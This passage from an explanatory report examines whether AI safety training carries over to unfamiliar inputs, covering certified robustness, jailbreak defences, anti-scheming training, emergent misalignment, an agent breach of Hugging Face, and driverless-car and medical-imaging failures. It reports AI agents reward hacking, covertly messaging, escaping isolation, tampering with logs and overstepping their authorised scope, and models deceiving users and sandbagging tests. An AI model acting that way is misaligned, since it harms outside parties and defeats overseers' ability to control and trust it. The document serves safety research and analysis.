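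To show that training examples don't guarantee safety, sceptics need only one harmful rule that fits the data and that training might produce. Predicting that a particular system will be harmful is a much stronger claim, and counting the harmful rules that fit doesn't establish it. In the example with eight inputs, the 70 rules that answer yes to exactly four inputs were together no more probable than the single rule that always answers no. Sceptics would have to show that training tends to produce the harmful rules, which requires the same knowledge of how training selects rules that a safety certificate does.

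## How well the safety training of language models carries over

Developers use a finite set of examples to train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and act honestly. People then send the model millions of requests that match none of the examples. The smoothness argument could show that its replies are safe only if there were a measure of distance between texts under which requests close together had similar safe replies. Researchers have tested directly whether the trained behaviour carries over by training models in some situations and observing them in others.

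### Distance between texts

If distance means the number of changed words, a harmless request can be closer to a dangerous one than to its own rewording. "How do I kill this process?", a question about a stuck computer program, differs by one word from "How do I kill this person?", but only the first should get a helpful answer. "My program has frozen, so what should I type to close it?" shares almost no words with the first question and should get the same answer.

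*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single measure of distance between inputs can suit every task. A program that labels sentence structure should treat "I am happy" and "I am sad" alike because they have the same grammar, but a program that labels mood should distinguish them.

A distance based on meaning would be better, but current ones are unreliable. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate for systems that look up documents for a language model. The certificate requires harmless rewordings to stay closer to the original query than changes of meaning do, but a long paraphrase is often farther from the original than a short negation. When the harmless changes affected only spacing, capitals and punctuation, the certificate worked for 97% of queries if the harmful change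 was a wrong name and 87% if it was a negation. Full paraphrases changed the system's top ten documents in more than 80% of cases.

### Certificates for a few changed characters

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "Happy" and "sad" are four edits apart. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use this distance to certify small text classifiers. They calculate a limit G on how much one edit can change the gap between two classes' scores. If the gap is M, the answer can't change within

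M / G

edits, rounded down. With a gap of 2.7 and a G of 1, the answer survives any two edits. As in Lipschitz networks for images, they get G by multiplying the constants of the layers, and they train each network with its layers scaled so that G is at most 1.

The table shows the results for the version of each classifier with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Texts | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
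|---|---|---|---|
| News items, by topic | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Full film reviews | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Real and fake news articles | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The last row is based on only 50 articles. Within both the news items and the review sentences, longer texts were easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them.

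Part of the loss occurs because the bound is loose. A news item can have more than 85,000 variants within one edit. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the news classifier on all of them, its answer was right and stable for 62% of the items, but they could certify only 39%. Checking every variant took about 29 seconds per item, instead of a hundredth of a second, and was impractical for two edits. Ordinary training gave more accurate classifiers, with up to 89% accuracy on the review sentences, but their G was too large to certify any of their answers.

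A robustness certificate can be too broad even if it covers only one-letter edits. Changing one letter turns "The drug is now safe for infants" into "The drug is not safe for infants". If a certificate for a classifier of medical advice covers this edit, the classifier must give both sentences the same label, so it is wrong about one of them, as with the altered handwritten digits.

The method doesn't cover the transformers that language models use. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they first group characters into tokens, so one edit can change several tokens at once. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring distance inside the network, between the lists of numbers that a hidden layer produces for two inputs. For each input, they take the average over other inputs of

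(difference in loss) / (distance in the hidden layer).

If two inputs are 2 apart in the hidden layer and their losses differ by 0.5, the ratio of loss difference to distance is 0.25. A low average ratio limits the probability that a small move in the hidden layer changes the loss a lot. This works for any kind of input, but the guarantee is statistical and by design gives little weight to atypical inputs, which are the ones in question here. The distance also depends on what the network has learned, so a dangerous request counts as close to a harmless one if the network represents them almost identically.

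### Certificates for added text

People sometimes add text to a harmful request to stop a model from recognising that it is harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to certify a filter against such additions without using smoothness. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole request, then on the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20 tokens. It rejects the request if the filter flags any of these versions.

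Suppose the filter recognises a certain harmful request, and someone adds 15 tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions that the procedure checks is the original request, so the procedure must reject the lengthened request, whatever the 15 tokens are. This holds even if small changes to a request sharply change the filter's output. The filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests is therefore a lower limit on the procedure's detection rate when people add up to 20 tokens. The filter's rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests for a filter based on the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 requests for a smaller model trained for the task. With these filters, the procedure passed 97% and 98% of safe requests, respectively.

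The number of checks rises steeply when the additions can be anywhere in the request. For a request of 100 tokens, including the additions, there are 20 versions to check if the additions are at the end, and 1,810 if they form one block in any position. If they are scattered, even six added tokens require about 1.3 billion checks. On the short requests that Kumar and colleagues used, the smaller filter took 28 seconds per request to cover six scattered tokens.

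Checking more shortened versions of a request also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, the procedure would reject about 2% of safe requests when it checked 20 versions of each and 84% when it checked 1,810. In practice, the mistakes overlap, and training the filter on shortened versions of safe requests reduces false alarms. The smaller filter still passed 98% of safe requests when the procedure covered blocks of up to 30 tokens.

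The certificate covers only additions to a request, because erasing text cannot recover a request that someone has reworded or translated. The 92% is also an average over one collection of harmful requests, so it is weak evidence about kinds of harm that the collection leaves out.

Another type of guarantee puts an upper limit on the average error of a judge, a language model that rates whether other models' replies are safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes a small adjustment to a trained model. The limit depends on the complexity of the adjustment rather than the size of the whole model, so it can be informative even with little data. It can cover deliberate attempts to get round safety training, as long as the judge's examples came from the same distribution of attempts. But the guarantee holds only while the model that writes the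 replies, its settings and instructions, and the mix of requests all stay the same. If any of these changes, the developer needs a new guarantee.

### Refusals that covered too few kinds of request

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that refusal training failed partly because its examples covered a much narrower range of text than the models had first learned from. A model could therefore understand a request in an unusual form and answer it competently, even though it refused the same request in plain English. The unusual request was too far from any example of a refusal, which violates the third premise of the smoothness argument. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve this, because a model that understands more kinds of input needs safety training that covers more kinds too.

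Developers have since trained some models to consult written rules and reason about them before replying, which could help with requests unlike any of the training examples. Companies also run separate classifiers that screen for dangerous use, so a request in an unusual form has to get past these as well as the model's own refusals. OpenAI has such classifiers for hacking and switches them off when measuring a model's capabilities. But the classifiers were also trained on examples, so unfamiliar forms remain a weakness that developers have to test for.

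### Training against covert actions

The clearest evidence that safety training carries over comes from a joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Examples include sabotaging useful work and deliberately underperforming on a test.

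Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and apply them in their reasoning. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to assume that an action breaks the rules if it is unsure, and to follow the rules in unfamiliar situations. The paper describes the training situations as narrow, covering only one type of covert action, secretly breaking rules.

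The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations, including software engineering, office work and strategic games. Different researchers had built them independently, using other methods. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI reports that in new situations the models again quoted the rules and used them to decide what to do.

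This is a large effect from narrow training, and it counts against the view that good conduct hardly carries over, but it doesn't guarantee good conduct. A model that took covert actions in 0.4% of such tasks would take about 4,000 a day if it performed a million tasks a day. Some of the remaining failures were serious. In a few cases the model ignored the rules, and in a very few it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

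The effect also held up reasonably well in two further tests. When researchers then trained o4-mini in other skills, such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still less than a tenth of the original 8.7%. Apollo Research noticed that the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. In the other test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then trained it against covert actions. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, although they still found situations where the model pursued it. They did not train the model to resist the second round of training, so the result may not apply to a model that tries to preserve its goals.

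The improvement was much smaller in conversations that represented ordinary use, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. The training reduced the rate of deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of about two instead of thirty. OpenAI measured deception differently in the two settings and warns against comparing the rates directly. Still, the training probably helps less in ordinary use than it did in the 26 evaluations.

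### Whether the models recognised the tests

One possible reason for the difference is that the models could tell they were being tested. o3 mentioned this in its written reasoning in 2.3% of runs before the training and 4.5% afterwards, while o4-mini went from 0.9% to 5.5%. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added remarks about being tested to o3's reasoning, and more common when they removed such remarks.

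Remarks of this kind can explain only part of the improvement. Suppose that, in the 4.5% of runs in which o3 mentioned a test, it avoided covert action only because it thought it was being tested. Its rate of covert action would otherwise have been at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, assuming that both figures describe the same runs, which is still far below the 13% before the training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before the training.

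This calculation could miss some cases, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. If that happens, the ordinary conversations are the better guide, because they look least like a test.

Test awareness also rises without any safety training. OpenAI compared an early and a late version of a model from training that aimed only at greater skill, and the share of runs in which the model explicitly mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. At a share of 20%, the same calculation could no longer rule out that awareness explained the whole improvement.

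A model may also learn to aim for the approval of whatever is grading it, a tendency called reward-seeking. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking, even as visible misbehaviour becomes rarer. A reward-seeking model would behave well in an unfamiliar situation if it expected a strict grader there, and its test results would look the same as an honest model's.

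### Narrow training that changed conduct broadly

Bad conduct can also spread far beyond the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

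In a control experiment, users asked for the same kind of flawed code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone did not cause the hostility. What mattered was whether the examples implied that the assistant was deceptive, as the original ones did, or helpful, as in the control. One possible explanation is that a general change of character is simpler for a network to learn than a rule about code alone, in line with the preference for simplicity discussed in the previous section. The hidden-goal experiment fits this pattern, because after learning to sabotage its successor, o4-mini also took more covert actions unrelated to that goal.

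Training a language model on code with security flaws changed its answers to questions about the future of humanity, even though the two subjects are far apart by any ordinary measure of distance between texts. This is hard to reconcile with a safety argument based on closeness. A developer who checks a model only near the topics of its latest training could miss such a change.

The tendency of narrow training to change a model's behaviour broadly can also help developers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns inside the network that corresponded to a hostile character, and training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's good behaviour. The training against covert actions may have worked similarly, with a narrow set of honest examples making the model more honest in general.

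In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn reward hacking on programming tasks, which means earning the reward by cheating instead of doing the work as intended. The model then also tried to sabotage research and cooperated with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks.

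Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misconduct, presumably because it no longer implied a dishonest character. This suggests that the variety of situations in safety training matters, and that examples teach a model something about its general character as well as the task. Both are patterns seen in experiments, and nobody has used them to derive a bound on how a given model will act in a new situation.

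### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of material that would help them pass a test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as about 1,200 agents in separate environments that were supposed to be isolated, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

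OpenAI published its own account and let in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised the findings under the same title. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept the results, and also tried to tamper with logs.

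OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns that contributed to an attack on a real company. The situation's distance from the training data is only part of the explanation.

The first is reward hacking. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded this. In July they did a larger version of what they had practised in training.

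The second is persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest took increasingly risky steps. Seemingly impossible tasks weren't entirely new to them either. OpenAI's technical report describes training tasks in May that were accidentally impossible because they required files the agents couldn't reach.

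Unauthorised communication is the clearest case of unintended generalisation. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together using tools provided for that purpose, and believes this is why other agents, without those tools, began leaving messages for one another. The rules "cooperate when it helps" and "cooperate when it is allowed" give the same results wherever cooperation is allowed, so that part of the training could not favour one over the other. However, the research model had also trained while earlier agents were already exchanging messages without permission, so the behaviour was familiar to it by July.

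Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. One paused because the action it was considering seemed unauthorised, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An agent working alone would not have faced that pressure, so the situation itself was unusual.

Several agents wrote in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was probably outside the limits of their task. They had recognised the problem in an unfamiliar setting, but some went ahead anyway. This complicates the hope, described in the previous section, that good conduct carries over easily because recognising wrongdoing is easier than planning it.

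Awareness of the test had made covert actions rarer in the 2025 experiment, but here it had the opposite effect. Many agents already had the right answer but continued the attack because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the program contained no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

People and procedures also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that it did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages were.

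OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have classified the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is weak evidence about its released products and stronger evidence about its models without those safeguards. OpenAI's response includes more training for good conduct, as well as stricter isolation, less internet access and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Isolation can work even if good conduct does not carry over, although the July agents got past an earlier version of it.

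### A model withheld from release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This resembles what the July agents did, but it doesn't by itself show a failure on unfamiliar inputs. A model could also overstep its limits on ordinary tasks because training rewarded results more than restraint. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to compare how often the model overstepped on tasks like those in its training and on tasks unlike them. If the rates were similar, changing what the training rewards would probably help more than adding more varied examples.

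## Failures in vehicles and hospitals, and certification by limiting the conditions of use

Investigators have reconstructed some failures of driverless cars almost second by second, and researchers have done similar work on medical image models. From their findings, we can see which premise of the smoothness argument failed in each case. The inputs were often more ordinary than an overturned lorry. Engineers who certify such systems limit the conditions in which a system may run, rather than relying on smoothness alone.

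### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not planned for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was.

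The software first labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between those labels several times. It then labelled her a bicycle, an unknown object, and a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

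This violates the first premise, that the output changes slowly with the input. Herzberg's position changed steadily, but the predicted path jumped with every new label. The jumps mattered because the car had time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the software's braking limits.

Once the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment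 and supervision as contributing factors.

Uber's written limits for these tests allowed the cars to drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, away from highways and not in heavy rain or snow. The car was within all of these limits, on a dry road with street lighting. The limits covered roads, speeds and weather but not what pedestrians might do, so they permitted a situation that was new to the software.

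According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be right, but Uber knew this scenario in detail by then, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

### School buses after a software update

In many US states, drivers who meet a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm must wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early. According to the recall notice filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and some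 then drove on because their software wrongly calculated that they were in a bus's way.

The input was familiar, but the system had changed, and the fault had not appeared in earlier versions. The fourth premise requires the system to have been safe at the checked inputs, and checks on the old software don't establish that for the new software. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but they drove those miles before the faulty release. After that release, police issued 12 related citations in about seven weeks, and there were no collisions. At the fleet's rate of two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

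Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars met a school bus in Austin, Texas, and was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Researchers hope an uncertain system will stop and request help, as this car did, but a safety guarantee based on this depends on the answer being correct.

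In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

### Hundreds of dark traffic lights at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. From about 5 pm, there were far more of these requests than usual, and answers came late.

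Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Even so, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

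Such a fallback can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than the remote workers can answer them. If the workers can answer 40 requests a minute and 30 arrive, every car gets an answer almost at once. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Tests of one car at one junction would not reveal this delay.

Each car's view of its junction could be very close to one that Waymo had checked. The important difference was the number of other cars waiting for help, which no camera recorded. As on the shuttle's wet road, the third premise failed because the distance between inputs left out something that mattered for safety.

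In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in assistance requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them. These changes should help in the next blackout, but perhaps not if some other event causes many cars to request help at once.

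### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). On new images from the same two systems, the network scored a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it 93% of the time. On images from a third hospital system, it did so 82% of the time.

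About 34% of the images from one of the training systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A rule based only on where each image came from would therefore have scored 86% on the combined data. Another network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image. This doesn't prove how much of the first network's performance came from recognising the hospital, but the cue was available and would have helped little at the third hospital system.

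The third premise is again the weak one. Two X-rays can be close in a network's features because the same department took them, which is irrelevant to whether either patient is ill. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same problem in networks trained to detect COVID-19. These networks were nearly perfect on images from their own sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Testing at one outside hospital is useful, but a model that passes there may still fail at another.

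### Writing down where a system may run

Safety engineers usually certify a system for an operating domain. They list the permitted conditions, gather evidence that the training and test data cover them, monitor for departures, and provide a fallback for when departures occur. For robotaxis, a regulator can approve a document that defines the domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to an expansion that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025 to add areas including San Diego and Sacramento.

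Showing that data cover a domain is hard because the combinations of conditions multiply. If engineers distinguish ten kinds of road, six kinds of weather, four levels of light and five densities of traffic, there are 1,200 combinations, and 100 drives in each would take 120,000 drives. Another condition with ten values would raise that to 1.2 million. Herzberg's crossing would still have fallen into a well-covered combination, a dry city road with street lighting, because nobody had listed where pedestrians cross as a condition.

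Some boundaries are also easier to enforce than others. Uber's software could not start self-driving mode outside a mapped route, but the human operators had to notice bad weather themselves.

When a system fails, its operator can restrict the conditions in which it runs much faster than engineers can repair the software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, then drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for hazards that get gradually worse, but a car has to stop if the water is too deep. This case violates the second premise, that what counts as safe changes slowly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo the same day ruled out driving at times and places with a high risk of flooded fast roads, while it worked on a permanent fix. Cars were still entering flooded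 streets in May, when Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas.

The limits on conditions of use can be too broad. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more entered lanes under construction near San Francisco by driving between cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

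On 5 November, three of Waymo's cars entered another construction zone. A day later, one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's motorways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped offering motorway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

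According to Waymo's own data, cited in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That figure is an average over all the driving, most of it far from any construction site, so even if it is exactly right, it doesn't contradict the DMV's concern about workers at those sites.

### Aviation and road standards

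Aviation has some of the strictest targets. The expected rate of failures that would destroy a large airliner must be below one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule for clean test records, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on independent backups and on limiting what any one component can do.

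The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies a similar approach to machine learning in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers must define an operating domain for the learned component itself, including the ranges of its inputs, show that their data are complete and representative of that domain, and give measurable bounds on how well the model generalises. The system must monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain's ranges and distribution.

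This addresses the third premise more directly than a list of permitted weather does. But in practice the bound on generalisation has to come from tests, so it is an average over the operating domain and depends on the data covering that domain in the right proportions.

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint effort to turn such principles into a common certification process. The resulting standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service. That restriction makes sense given the school-bus failures, since evidence about a model that keeps changing soon goes out of date.

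For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and give evidence that the risk from unknown ones is also low enough. Construction zones with cones were a known hazard for Waymo by June 2026, and the November incidents suggest that its repair did not cover enough variations of these zones.

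Engineers cannot list the unknown scenarios, but they can estimate roughly how common they are. The Good–Turing method does this by counting the kinds of event seen exactly once. If 10,000 drives produced 30 kinds of event once each, the chance that the next drive brings a new kind is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The estimate assumes that the next drive comes from the same distribution, so it would not have accounted for a citywide blackout. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new event will be.

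ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for the AI components of road vehicles. It covers a component's whole life, including the choice of data and monitoring after release, and calls for developers to justify their safety claims in an organised argument.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument of this kind. Its main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment, and this rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. For the driverless shuttle, the main claim might be that it will not hit anyone on a certain dry route. One smaller claim is that its speed never changes by more than 0.4 m/s per metre, and the evidence is a calculation from its weights. Another is that the road is dry whenever the shuttle runs, and the evidence might be tests of a moisture sensor.

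Writing out the argument makes it easier to see when new evidence undermines it. If the sensor misses black ice, anyone can trace which claims no longer hold. The same would be true of an AI company's training run. A safety case for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face incident would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet. Given that written claim, the first warning in May that agents were getting online should have delayed the test until someone repaired the isolation or found another argument for the test's safety.

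But people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in the design, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case therefore needs independent reviewers who look for faults in it and have the power to delay the system's use.

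### An operating domain for a general-purpose model

People use general-purpose language models for everything from recipes to software, so it is doubtful whether anyone can define an operating domain for one. The best counterargument is that developers need to define a domain only for each product, not for the model itself. For example, a company that uses a language model to read invoices and propose payments can specify the kinds of document, the languages and the suppliers, test the product on a representative sample, and send anything outside those limits to a clerk.

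Certification can also limit the system's actions instead of its inputs. If separate software refuses any payment above £100 or to an unknown account, those limits hold whatever the invoice contains and however steeply the model's output changes. Engineers already know how to verify such simple software. Rushby's observation that regulators certify whole aircraft, not their software, supports this approach, because the safety of the whole product doesn't have to depend entirely on the model.

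Neither kind of limit works as well for an open-ended assistant. Instruments can measure weather and speed, but a limit such as "no dangerous chemistry" depends on what a request means. Another learned classifier would have to enforce it, and that classifier can also fail on unfamiliar requests. Some people will deliberately disguise requests to get past the limit, a problem that doesn't arise with weather. Limiting the assistant's actions doesn't help much when the harmful output is text that a person reads.

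Agents that write and run programs fall in between. Developers can restrict which files and networks they reach, but one permitted tool may have thousands of uses, and isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful to the people paying for it, so developers face steady pressure to relax it. A new version of the model may also need new evidence, as Waymo's school-bus fault did, even if the written domain stays the same.

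An operating domain therefore seems feasible for products with narrow tasks and few permitted actions. For an assistant that answers anyone's questions on any subject, a list of permitted conditions precise enough to test would exclude most of what people use it for. Developers could still start with narrow uses and add others as evidence accumulates, as robotaxi companies have done with cities. Waymo's experience on motorways suggests that developers should also be ready to withdraw some uses.
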